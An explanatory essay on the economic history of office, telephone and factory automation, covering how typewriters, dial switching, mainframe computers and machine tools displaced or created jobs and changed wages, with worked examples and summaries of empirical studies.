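# What the computerisation of office, factory and accounting work did to jobs and wages

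## How automation can raise or lower employment and pay

Computerisation is the transfer of tasks from people to computers or computer-controlled machines. Firms began handing accounting and loan processing to computers in the 1950s, and computer-controlled metal-cutting machines spread through factories from the 1970s. Mechanical devices had replaced human work earlier. Between 1920 and 1940, automatic switches took over most of the work of local telephone operators in more than half of the US network (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020, *Answering the Call of Automation*).

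Routine tasks are those that someone can write down as explicit rules. According to Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, office jobs heavy in such tasks fell from 55 percent to 35 percent of employment among American women without a college degree between the early 1960s and 2022, while routine manual jobs fell from 25 percent to 12 percent among men without a degree. It is harder to establish whether computers caused those falls and whether workers ended up worse off, and people who debate these questions often mean different things by "worse off".

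### Tasks and occupations

A task is a single activity within a job, such as typing a letter or reconciling a bank statement. An occupation is a category that censuses and surveys use to group jobs with similar tasks. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. This is useful because machines usually take over only a few of those tasks at a time. For example, a bookkeeper may use software to add up columns but still have to track down missing receipts.

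Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Most still existed in some form. Some had disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service (boarding-house keepers) or because another technology made it obsolete (telegraph operators). Bessen attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation. This is a lenient test, since an occupation that had lost nine-tenths of its workers would still count as surviving.

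Even a narrow task can be hard to automate when other work depends on how it is done. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business, took nearly a century to automate the connecting of calls. In a separate history of the company, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that nearly every other activity in the business had grown up around the operators, so AT&T had to reorganise those activities before automatic switches could be profitable.

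### Three effects on the demand for labour

When a machine takes over a task, demand falls for the people who used to do it. This is called the displacement effect. But the machine also makes production cheaper, which leads to more output or spending and so raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, such as writing the programs for a machine tool that a machinist once controlled by hand.

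Many new technologies displace no workers. A firm that replaces a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, is using a better machine for a task that a machine already did. In Restrepo's model, such an improvement can raise everyone's wages equally.

The telephone case helps distinguish these effects. Dial service changed prices and quality only modestly, so the productivity effect cannot have been large. Jobs for typists, secretaries and restaurant workers still grew in cities that adopted dial, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as reinstatement. They note, however, that clerical and restaurant work were not new; employers had found new uses for a kind of worker who had become easier to hire.

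In Restrepo's formula, if workers cannot move into other groups' tasks, the percentage change in a group's wage is roughly the percentage growth in total output minus the percentage of its tasks that the group has lost. Suppose, as an invented example, that workers receive 60 percent of national income, including 10 percent that goes to payroll and filing clerks. Software takes over a tenth of the clerks' tasks, which account for 1 percent of national income, and does them 30 percent more cheaply. The direct saving is therefore 0.3 percent of national income. Once firms have added the capital that the software requires, output is about 2.2 percent higher. Other workers' wages rise by the same percentage, the clerks' wage falls by nearly 8 percent, and the average wage rises by about half a percent.

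The rise in the average wage follows partly from assuming that markets are competitive and that firms can get as much capital as they want at a constant cost. The clerks' loss depends on how easily they can move into other work. If they could move easily, the loss would be spread thinly across workers and everyone's wage would rise. The clerks' loss also depends on how much money the technology saves. Restrepo calls technologies that displace people while saving little "so-so", and these are the most likely to leave a group poorer in absolute terms.

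### Twice as many invoices per clerk

A hypothetical firm employs 100 clerks to process invoices for other companies. Each clerk handles 50 invoices a day, so the firm processes 5,000 a day. New software lets each clerk handle 100. If customers wanted no more invoices processed than before, the firm would need only 50 clerks.

Customers may want more, though, because the price falls. If clerks' wages are the firm's only cost, wages do not change, and competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving, the price per invoice halves.

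| Demand after the price halves | Invoices a day | Clerks needed | Elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Up by half | 7,500 | 75 | 0.58 |
| Doubles | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Triples | 15,000 | 150 | 1.58 |

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by one percent. (The last column assumes it is the same at every price.) Bessen derives the effect on jobs from the fact that employment equals the quantity demanded divided by output per worker. When output per worker rises by one percent, the price falls by one percent and demand rises by the elasticity, while the labour needed for each unit falls by one percent. Employment therefore changes by the elasticity minus one, in percent, so the firm hires clerks if the elasticity is above one and cuts them if it is below one. When the elasticity is above one,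 faster technical progress makes employment grow faster, contrary to what most people expect.

Demand must respond more strongly to price to preserve jobs when wages are only part of the firm's costs. If wages are half of costs and other costs per unit do not change, doubling each clerk's output cuts the price by a quarter, and the firm keeps all 100 clerks only if the elasticity of demand is at least about 2.4. If the software does the entire job, the firm needs no clerks however much demand grows.

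Elasticities also change over time. By Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, the elasticity of demand for US cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. It fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He attributes this to people valuing some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but will buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, each price cut leads people to buy it for new uses, but once everyone has curtains, a further cut sells very little. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, and employment grew. Between 1958 and 2011, production jobs in US broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, though imports account for some of that.

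All of this concerns one firm or one industry. Restrepo objects to economists who treat the elasticity of demand as the key to automation's effect on the whole economy. The elasticity determines how sales and jobs move between firms and industries, but not whether the clerks who leave the invoice firm find other work, or at what wage.

### Five meanings of "a net loss for labour"

The claim that automation is a net loss for labour could be any of these, each measured against what would have happened without the technology:

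- The affected occupation has fewer jobs.
- The economy as a whole has fewer jobs.
- Wages are lower, either on average or for a particular group.
- The labour share is smaller. This is the part of the value produced that goes to workers as wages and benefits.
- Incumbent workers, meaning those already in the occupation when the technology arrived, suffer lasting losses of work or pay.

These measures can easily move in different directions. In the invented wage example above, the average wage rises while the clerks' wage falls, and the labour share drops from 60 percent to 59.

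The effects in real cases are just as mixed. After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators dropped by 50 to 80 percent, yet Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the employment rate of young women there. The jobs young women took instead paid about the same or slightly less. Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working, and those who were working were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

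In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) studied computer numerical control (CNC) machine tools, which cut or form metal under the control of a program rather than a machinist. Where an industry's exposure to these tools was ten percentage points higher, production jobs were down by 12 log points, but total employment barely changed in the local areas where such industries were located. The labour share in exposed industries fell by 1.6 points, but that result disappears when the researchers control for the make-up of the workforce or for import competition, so it deserves less weight than the fall in production jobs.

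A log point measures proportional change and equals a difference of 0.01 in natural logarithms. For small changes, a log point is close to one percent, so a fall of 12 log points is a fall of about 11 percent. The gap is much wider for large changes, and a rise of 100 log points is a rise of 172 percent.

### Isolating a technology's effect

Comparing the number of jobs before and after automation does not isolate its effect, because other things were changing at the same time. Restrepo names institutions and globalisation as rival explanations for the labour-market trends that accompanied the decline of routine jobs. The problem is more basic for telephone operators, because many young women of the time left paid work as they grew older, often when they married, whether or not their exchange had switched to dial. Using the number of operators who had stopped working by 1930 to measure the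 effect of automatic switching would wrongly include many of these departures.

Researchers want to know how many jobs there would have been without the technology. Nobody can observe that number, so they look for a substitute measure.

One way to estimate the effect of automation is to compare places that adopted it at different times. AT&T converted cities to dial telephone service one by one, and in the smaller ones it usually switched every subscriber at once. Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted by 1940. They compared changes in young women's work in the converted cities with changes in the others, a method economists call an event study. A national slump affects both groups, so the comparison largely removes its effect. It would not remove the effect of a local shock that arrived at the same time as dial service. Employment, marriage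 and schooling had followed parallel trends in the two groups before conversion, which is reassuring, and local shocks would have had to coincide with conversion in city after city to explain the results.

Machine tools have no such clear adoption dates. Factories choose when to buy them, and a factory that buys because orders are booming will show job growth that the machine did not cause. Boustan and colleagues therefore based their measure of exposure on the mix of tools that seven metalworking industries owned in 1958, which predates the technology and so could not be affected by later buying decisions. For each type of tool, they measured the computer-controlled share of exports from Japan, Germany and Italy, then weighted those shares by the 1958 mix. An industry with half its tool value in lathes and half in presses would have an exposure of 50 percent in a year when 80 percent of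 exported lathes and 20 percent of exported presses were computer-controlled.

Exposure only predicts adoption, although here it does so well. Its correlation with the computer-controlled share of tools that factories had installed was 0.74. A more serious concern is that industries with many lathes may have had other troubles in the same decades. The comparison also covers only seven industries.

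Neither method shows what happened to particular people, since a city's employment rate can stay the same while one set of workers replaces another. Researchers have to follow individuals to find that out. Ordinary census matching cannot trace women who changed their surname on marriage, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to link them from one census to the next. They compared operators in converted cities with operators elsewhere, and also with closely matched women in other jobs. People in online family trees are not a random sample, so the researchers reweighted the data to allow for this. A census every ten years also misses whatever happened in between.

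### From one town or firm to the whole country

Event studies and exposure measures estimate the difference between more and less affected places or industries. Scaling that difference up to a national total can give a badly wrong answer.

Employment can rise at firms that adopt robots while falling across their industry. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examined 55,390 French firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters increased their employment, but they had grown by taking business from competitors, so comparing them with non-adopters would wrongly suggest that robots create jobs. According to MIT News, hours worked rose by 10.9 percent at adopting firms, while a 20-point increase in robot use was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in employment across the industry.

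Comparisons between places have the same weakness. In *Regional Data in Macroeconomics*, Chodorow-Reich (2019) describes a model in which a subsidy to one region draws workers from all the others while the national workforce stays fixed. Suppose, for example, that ten towns have 1,000 workers each, and the subsidised town attracts ten workers from each of the other nine. Its employment grows by 9 percent and employment in each of the others shrinks by 1 percent. Comparing them shows a gap of 10 percentage points, although total employment has not changed.

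Chodorow-Reich identifies three sources of error in using comparisons between towns to estimate national effects. The comparison towns are also slightly affected, which distorts the measured difference. Effects too small to notice in any one town can add up to a large national effect. Some responses occur only when the whole country is affected. For example, a central bank may cut interest rates when the whole country loses jobs, but not when one town does.

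Estimating the national effect takes a model as well as data. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared US commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people live and work. One more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure to robots. Their estimates for the whole country are smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42 percent, because buyers everywhere benefit from cheaper goods and the income from robots spreads beyond the places that install them. The size of this adjustment depends on their assumptions about trade between zones, which the local comparison cannot test.

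## Typewriters, bookkeeping machines and telephone switchboards before 1940

Office clerks in the early 1870s wrote letters by hand, and often wrote out a second copy for the firm's records. Remington began selling the first successful typewriter in 1874, but marketed it to authors and had sold only 1,200 by 1882 (Rashid 2025, *Keys to Upward Mobility*). Businesses then began buying it, and Remington sold 14,000 in 1887. An early advertisement promised 30 to 60 words a minute, more than twice the speed of a pen. With carbon paper, a typist could also make the copy while typing the letter.

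### From copyists to typists

The typewriter replaced copying by hand, yet office employment grew enormously. The table below compares counts of all US clerical workers, from the Early Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers*, with Rashid's census counts of typists, secretaries and stenographers (who took dictation in shorthand). The two counts use slightly different definitions.

| Year | All clerical workers | Women | Typists, stenographers and secretaries | Women |
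|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 150,000 | 4% | 1,866 | 12% |
| 1900 | 708,000 | 30% | 106,857 | 75% |
| 1910 | 1,524,000 | 38% | 340,392 | 78% |
| 1920 | 2,838,000 | 49% | 668,414 | 87% |
| 1930 | 3,739,000 | 53% | 984,493 | 92% |

Rashid concludes that the typewriter replaced very few workers and mostly created new jobs. The 1880 count of 1,866 people probably understates how many it affected, since the census would have recorded a clerk who spent every morning copying letters simply as a clerk. But even among men, the number of clerical workers rose from about 72,000 in 1870 to nearly 1.8 million in 1930. Some copyists may still have lost their jobs, which cannot be seen in totals like these.

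Employers could save money by hiring women for the new jobs, since they paid women about half as much as men for clerical work. Typing required literacy and some training, and more women were getting both. The Young Women's Christian Association in New York offered a typing course in 1881, before business colleges did. Typing paid well by the standards of women's work. A typist in New York could earn up to $20 a week in 1888, compared with $17.70 for a teacher.

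Scholars disagree about how far machines brought women into offices. *De-Skilling and Technological Change* discusses a common account in which office machines made clerical work less skilled and so opened it to women. The historian Margery Davies put more weight on relations between the sexes and on wider economic change. *Woman's Place* quotes Davies as saying that women's place at the typewriter was "historically specific rather than ordained by nature". The counts above give Davies some support, because fewer than half of the women in clerical work in 1920 or 1930 were typists, stenographers or secretaries. On the other side, Rashid points out that general clerical work, which was older than the typewriter, still employed more men than women.

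Rashid also tried to measure the typewriter's effect on women's employment by comparing counties according to the industries they had before typewriters spread. Insurance companies, railways and law firms later hired many typists, so counties with many jobs in those industries were likely to gain more typing jobs. The share of women in the labour force rose by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points more where the predicted growth in typists was one point higher. Rashid roughly calculates that nearly 1.7 million fewer women would have been in the labour force in 1920 without the typewriter.

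That national figure looks high, because only 584,000 women were typists, stenographers or secretaries that year. Indirect effects could explain part of the gap. Rashid found, for example, that Black women entered domestic service as white women left housework for offices. But insurers and railways were also hiring other kinds of clerk, so the estimate may include the general growth of offices as well as the effect of the typewriter.

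### Machines and the bookkeeper's job

A bookkeeper in a nineteenth-century firm typically recorded each transaction, added up the columns, balanced the accounts and explained the results to the owner. Adding machines and calculators became common in offices between 1885 and 1915, and later bookkeeping machines could print an entry and update the running balance in one operation. These machines let employers split the job between machine operators, mostly women, who recorded and added the figures, and accountants, who decided how to classify costs and checked whether the books were right.

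Sharon Hartman Strom traced this change from 1910 to 1950 in a chapter of the National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1987). The number of bookkeepers grew, and eventually most of them were women. Bookkeepers' work became more closely tied to machines, and their prospects narrowed. Strom gives the reorganisation of office work as much weight as the machines. This seems right, because a calculator allows adding to be separated from judgement, but a manager has to decide to assign them to different people.

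The new jobs operating office machines paid about as much as other women's office jobs, such as typing and working a telephone switchboard, according to a 1926 survey that Feigenbaum and Gross use. Women replaced men more slowly in bookkeeping than in typing, probably because typing was a new occupation with few men already in it.

It would be wrong to give the machines all the credit for the growth in bookkeeping jobs. Cheaper bookkeeping may have led firms to keep more records, which would be a productivity effect. But firms were also becoming larger and more complex, and managers wanted more records anyway. (Electronic bookkeeping, which came later, had different effects on clerks and accountants.)

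### What a switchboard operator did

Every telephone line in a district ran to a switchboard at the local exchange. When a caller picked up the telephone, a lamp lit and an "A" operator asked for the number. Sometimes she could connect the two lines herself by plugging in a cord. More often she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other subscriber and completed the connection. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. At busy times an A operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's companion study of AT&T, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021).

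About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators in 1920. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so many more women held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 did. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.

Mechanical switching let callers make local calls without an operator. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses down the line, which moved a series of selector switches at the exchange to connect the call to the right number. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. This was harder work that needed more experience, so the remaining operators tended to be older.

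### Why it took AT&T so long

Almon Strowger invented the first mechanical telephone switch in 1889. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money. Its engineers began recommending the equipment for large cities in 1917, and the company installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of the telephones in AT&T's system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Dial replaced the last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

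Telephone numbers had to change before customers could dial their own calls. In a large city, a caller asked the operator for an exchange by name, followed by four digits. Callers couldn't dial a name using only numbers, so AT&T put letters on the dial and had them use the first three letters of the exchange. AT&T also needed new handsets and directories, a different way to time calls for billing, and sometimes new buildings. It used newspapers, radio and film previews to teach customers to dial.

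These obstacles explain the delay before 1919 better than the delay over the next six decades. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the later delay to the size of local markets. With 45,000 subscribers there are more than a billion possible pairs of callers, so operators in a big city had to pass calls through more switchboards, and each connection cost more. Small towns did not have this problem, so dial service saved AT&T little there until the equipment improved or the town grew.

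However, some independent telephone companies installed Strowger's system early even in small rural exchanges, where it was difficult to staff a switchboard all night. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that being a regulated monopoly weakened AT&T's interest in cutting costs, because the company could use spending on new equipment to justify higher prices to its regulators. Their argument is plausible but difficult to test with the history of a single company.

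### Comparing cities before and after dial

Adoption was slow nationally but sudden in each city. After two or three years of preparation, workers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment within minutes, which was known as a cutover. Similar cities often switched years apart. The Massachusetts mill town of Lawrence had its cutover in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939.

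Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Because larger cities tended to switch earlier, they allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. AT&T might also have automated where jobs were about to become plentiful, which would have hidden the harm to workers, so they adjusted for the job growth that each city's mix of industries predicted. This did not change the results.

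### What later cohorts of young women did instead

Young operators' jobs fell steeply and permanently right after a cutover. "Young" here means white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. About 40 percent of this group had paid work of any kind, and a cutover barely changed that share, by an estimated 0.03 percentage points.

This estimate is less precise than it sounds. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, while the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points. The employment rate alone therefore cannot quite rule out that every lost job went unreplaced. Changes in other occupations help to fill the gap:

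| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16–20 (percentage points) | Change in share of working women aged 21–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Office machine operators | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
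| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

These figures are shares of employed women, so when one occupation's share falls, the combined share of the others must rise. If women had spread across the other occupations in proportion to their size, restaurant work's share would have risen by about 0.06 percentage points and that of typing and secretarial work by about 0.18. The actual increases were much larger, which suggests that employers in those fields wanted more workers.

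The youngest women were more likely to end up in restaurant work, which paid less than typing or telephone work. Across all working women aged 16 to 25, the typical pay of their occupations fell by one log point after a cutover. This average decline is small, but fewer than 2 percent of these women would otherwise have been operators, so their individual losses were large if the whole decline fell on them.

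Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take patient notes, for example. This pattern fits Feigenbaum and Gross's interpretation of the gains as reinstatement. In an earlier version of the study, they also found more classified advertisements for the growing occupations after cutovers. Dial service saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, which was too little to explain these jobs.

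Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that women crowded into these occupations and drove down wages, or that young white women pushed out other groups. But the census did not record wages until 1940, and their wage estimates could miss a change of as much as 10 percent in either direction. The evidence for reinstatement is therefore stronger on jobs than on pay.

### What happened to the operators themselves

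Feigenbaum and Gross started with 96,183 operators in the 1920 census and 61,110 in the 1930 census. More than a third appeared in FamilySearch's family trees, and about half of those were linked to the next census. This left 27,473 operators, roughly one in six of the original group. They compared the operators with women from the same neighbourhoods, and about three-quarters of operators had at least one match.

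Without a cutover, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than these neighbours to be working as operators ten years later. A cutover reduced that gap by 8 points, or a third. The proportional reduction was similar at every age, but the reduction in points was larger for older women because more of them would otherwise have stayed. A cutover lowered the chance of still being an operator by 12 to 14 points among women over 25, compared with 5 points among those aged 16 to 20.

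Very few operators moved to another job in the telephone industry or to a private switchboard at a hotel or hospital. Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of the operator jobs they lost. The estimate for younger women is around 3 or 4 points, but the difference between the age groups is within the margin of error.

Operators who still had jobs were 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry. Their new occupations typically paid 5.6 log points less than those of former operators in cities without a cutover. This figure uses women's median earnings in each occupation in 1940, so it misses any pay cuts within an occupation.

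For a 1933 report, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarise, Ethel Best of the US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 telephone operators in two cities who had been displaced by the switch to automatic exchanges. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before. Studies of other workers displaced in later decades have far better records of earnings.

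### Why newcomers did better

A woman who had spent years at a switchboard had skills and seniority that counted for little in other kinds of work, and she could find almost no other telephone employer because AT&T was usually the only telephone company in a city. A girl who left school after the cutover to dial service had no such experience to lose and could learn to type instead.

Part of the contrast comes from how the two groups are defined. Everyone in the first group had been an operator, but only a small fraction of the younger women would ever have become one, so the average for all young women would barely move even if those few did badly. The results show that later cohorts as a whole found work in the cities, but some newcomers may still have lost out.

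High turnover probably also reduced the harm to existing operators. If 40 percent of operators left each year and everyone was equally likely to leave, an exchange that stopped hiring permanent staff would lose nearly two-thirds of its existing operators in two years, about the time it took to prepare a cutover. In an occupation where people stay for decades, the same reduction would require many more dismissals.

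Later cohorts also benefited from the growth of office work. The number of women working as typists, stenographers and secretaries nearly doubled between 1920 and 1940. This national growth must have made the adjustment easier, but it does not explain all of it, because cities with cutovers gained more of these jobs than comparable cities without them. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after cutovers. Cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also replaced fewer of the lost jobs.

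## Mainframe computers and clerical jobs, 1950 to 1986

By the early 1950s, many large companies did their routine paperwork with punched cards. A clerk typed each sale or time sheet into a keypunch, which recorded it as a pattern of holes in a card. Other machines sorted the cards, added up the figures and printed the results, and clerks carried the cards from one machine to the next. An electronic computer could do most of these steps in a single run, because it stored the instructions along with the figures. Large computers that served a whole company later became known as mainframes.

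### What the first business computers did

*Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) describes 20 private offices visited by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They belonged to insurers, utilities, airlines, manufacturers and other large corporations, and had installed their computers between 1954 and 1956. Each system cost more than $1 million to buy or $25,000 a month to rent. All but one of the offices already used punched cards or similar machines, so the computer mostly replaced older equipment and the people who ran it.

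The offices first computerised large, repetitive jobs such as payroll, customer bills and insurance premiums. To run a payroll, a computer multiplied each worker's hours by the hourly rate, subtracted taxes and other deductions, and updated the worker's record. One manufacturer had taken five days to prepare a payroll for 2,000 employees, but with the computer it took two days for 4,000. An insurer that used to take four days to process 141,000 premium bills could process 200,000 in two days. These examples overstate the time saved, because they cover single operations and leave out the work of preparing for the computer.

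About 2,800 people worked in the units whose tasks the computers took over. More than 80 percent of them posted transactions to accounts, checked or filed records, did calculations, or ran keypunches and related machines. Very few were secretaries or wrote letters.

Computers also created jobs. About seven in ten of the people in the new computer units planned or wrote programs, and a quarter operated the equipment. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, counted 868 computer operators in the 1950 census and more than 400,000 in 1980. Keypunch operators were still needed to turn paper forms into cards or tape that a computer could read. Their job disappeared as cards fell out of use, and by 1986 the National Research Council listed it among the occupations that newer technology had made obsolete.

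Eight of Weinberg's offices used their computers to produce new information that they had previously found too expensive or difficult to collect, such as a weekly report on how efficiently a factory's workers did each job. This added to the clerical workload. Most of the companies ranked saving clerical labour as their main aim, but by this they meant getting more work from the same number of clerks, not necessarily employing fewer.

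### Predictions of mass displacement

In the mid-1950s some experts predicted that computers would displace large numbers of clerks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological change and employment* (1987). The popular press took up the idea, with *Collier's* asking "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" and *Fortune* writing of "office robots". IBM, the largest computer maker, tried to calm the public. As *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* recounts, the company helped sponsor the 1957 film *Desk Set*, a comedy in which a broadcaster's librarians fear that a computer will take their jobs but find that it only helps them.

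Fears that automation would cause mass unemployment became more credible as automatic machinery spread through factories and unemployment rose, averaging 5.8 percent between 1958 and 1962, compared with about 4 percent in the preceding years. In 1964 the US government set up a national commission on automation. Its 1966 report concluded that mass technological unemployment was unlikely as long as government policy kept total spending growing fast enough to employ everyone. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technology and Employment* (1987) notes that by the time the commission's report appeared, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent and public interest had faded.

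The number of clerical jobs grew as computers spread. The United States had about 5,400 computers in 1960 and more than 74,000 in 1970. Clerical workers rose from 12 percent of employed people in 1950 to 19.6 percent in 1980, when they numbered just over 19 million. Nearly 80 percent of them were women, up from about 60 percent, and more than a third of all employed women had a clerical job.

Hunt and Hunt's clerical figures are broad, though, and include cashiers, mail carriers and teachers' aides. The number of teachers' aides rose from 6,000 to over 200,000 for reasons that had little to do with computers. The total also hides occupations that shrank. In 1980, only about 3,300 people still operated tabulating machines, which processed punched cards. The number of typists fell by 23 percent during the 1970s after growing very quickly in the previous two decades.

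The prediction of a general collapse in clerical employment was wrong, at least for the first 25 years, although it might have grown even faster without computers.

### Twenty offices, nine layoffs

In the offices Weinberg studied, employment in the affected units was down by about 25 percent a year after the computer arrived, but only nine of the 2,800 employees had been laid off. Roughly one in six had quit, retired, died or taken leave, and about a third had moved to another position in the same unit or elsewhere in the office. A small majority still had the same positions.

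The companies could manage this because they had a long time to prepare. On average, nearly three years passed between the first studies of whether a computer would pay and its normal operation, including about 15 months of waiting for delivery. In that time most of the offices told employees about the computer, promised that nobody would lose their job, and stopped filling some vacancies. Seven of the 20 offices had unions, whose contracts set rules for transfers and seniority.

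It also helped that the affected units contained only about 5 percent of an average office's employees, because there were usually comparable clerical jobs nearby that a displaced bookkeeping-machine operator could learn quickly. Few of the telephone operators displaced by dial service had that option.

Relying on departures instead of layoffs protects current employees but leaves fewer openings for job seekers. Total employment at 17 of the offices grew by an average of 7 percent between December 1953 and December 1957, while clerical employment nationally grew by 15 percent. Computers do not account for the whole difference. A quarter of 5 percent is little more than 1 percent of an office's staff, far short of the eight-point gap, and six of the 17 offices grew by more than 15 percent. Still, Weinberg thought the computers had probably slowed the growth of office employment somewhat, particularly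 for part-time workers.

These conditions were about as favourable for clerks as they could have been. The companies were large, most were in fast-growing industries, and the economy was prosperous, so people left voluntarily and there was other work for those who stayed. The study also covered only a year in the affected units, and most of the companies were planning to move more work to their computers. It left out competitors without computers, which may have lost business and jobs.

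### Who got the better jobs

The new computer positions were at the top of the offices' clerical pay scales, and four out of five people who took them moved up a grade. Companies filled more than 80 percent of these positions from their own staff, but only 52 of the 915 people in the new jobs came from the units that the computers had affected. A typical new programmer was a man aged 25 to 34 who had some college education and had worked in accounting or in designing office procedures. Few women or older workers got these jobs.

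Nearly a third of the clerks who stayed in the affected units rose to a higher grade within the year and hardly any dropped to a lower one, although some of the promotions would have happened anyway. The average grade in these units rose partly because of these promotions and partly because companies had abolished low-paid positions as they fell vacant.

Zocalo Public Square's *How ‘Automation’ Made America Work Harder* gives a much darker account. It argues that employers bought computers hoping to shrink their clerical payrolls, found they could not, and used the machines to speed up the work instead. Mary Roberge, who worked for a Massachusetts insurance company in the 1950s, remembered stamping, punching and filing cards in an office with 20 female clerks for every male manager. Her employer restricted bathroom breaks and allowed no coffee breaks. She earned $47.50 a week in 1959.

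The two accounts are compatible, since Weinberg did not collect data on employees' attitudes, and a clerk can keep her grade while her work becomes faster and duller. Roberge's experience can't show that the computer was to blame, because punching and filing cards had been tedious for decades before it. The National Academy of Sciences cites a 1985 review by Flynn of almost 200 case studies of new technology in factories and offices, covering 1940 to 1982. It found that data processing and word processing tended to eliminate low-skill office jobs and create high-skill ones. But the 52 transfers suggest that the people who lost the low-skill jobs seldom got the high-skill ones.

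In 1986 a National Research Council panel still could not decide whether office technology had made clerical work better or worse overall. Workers in several surveys liked their new equipment because it spared them repetitive tasks such as retyping manuscripts. In other surveys, workers who used such equipment under strict quotas or close monitoring reported more symptoms of stress. This suggests that how employers managed the work mattered at least as much as the equipment itself.

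### Where the extra clerks came from

Hunt and Hunt, economists at the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, tried to explain the growth of clerical work by dividing it into parts. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 1,000 employees, 500 of them clerks. Over ten years, employment grows by 10 percent in the whole economy and by 30 percent at the bank, to 1,300. Clerks fall from 50 to 45 percent of the bank's staff, so it now employs 585 of them.

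If the number of clerks had grown only as fast as the economy, the bank would have 50 more. The bank's faster growth would have added another 100. The fall in clerks' share of the staff removes 65, leaving a gain of 85. Economists call that share the staffing ratio, and the effect of office technology should be easiest to see there.

| Reason for the change | Clerks at the invented bank | US clerical jobs, 1972–82 |
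|---|---|---|
| Growth of the whole economy | +50 | about +3,000,000 |
| Faster or slower growth of particular industries | +100 | about +600,000 |
| Change in the staffing ratio | −65 | at most +450,000 |
| Total | +85 | about +4,000,000 |

Nationally, clerks were still becoming slightly more common within industries after two decades of business computing. Hunt and Hunt think goods and services were coming to require more information, so that producing the same output took more paperwork. In finance, which relied heavily on computers, the clerical staffing ratio fell. But the growth of the economy and of finance itself added more than six clerical jobs for every one the falling ratio removed.

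This method is good at showing that growth can outweigh displacement, but less good at measuring the displacement itself. If computers removed a million clerical jobs and the demand for information added 1.4 million, the staffing ratio would show only the net gain of 400,000. Hunt and Hunt acknowledge that the ratio can change for reasons other than technology, and that broad industry groups can hide changes within them.

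They also looked for direct evidence that computers had made clerks more productive, but found little beyond undocumented articles in trade journals. Finance and insurance had invested at unusually high rates for 15 years without a matching improvement in measured productivity, which they called a puzzle. Perhaps the machines saved less than their makers promised. In a 1968 survey, only half of corporate computer users were convinced that their investment had paid off. Alternatively, the statistics may have missed improvements in services such as banking, whose output is hard to count.

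### Osterman's comparison of industries

Comparing industries that computerised to different degrees helps separate the effect of computers from the other causes of office growth. Osterman (1986), in *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers*, did this with a national survey of computer installations by industry, covering 1972 to 1978. Osterman asked whether computers only displaced clerks, or also created work for clerks and managers that made up for some of the loss.

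He found that, on balance, computing substantially reduced employment in both groups over these years. Employment in both began to recover a few years after an industry adopted more computing, but generally not by enough to make up for the initial loss.

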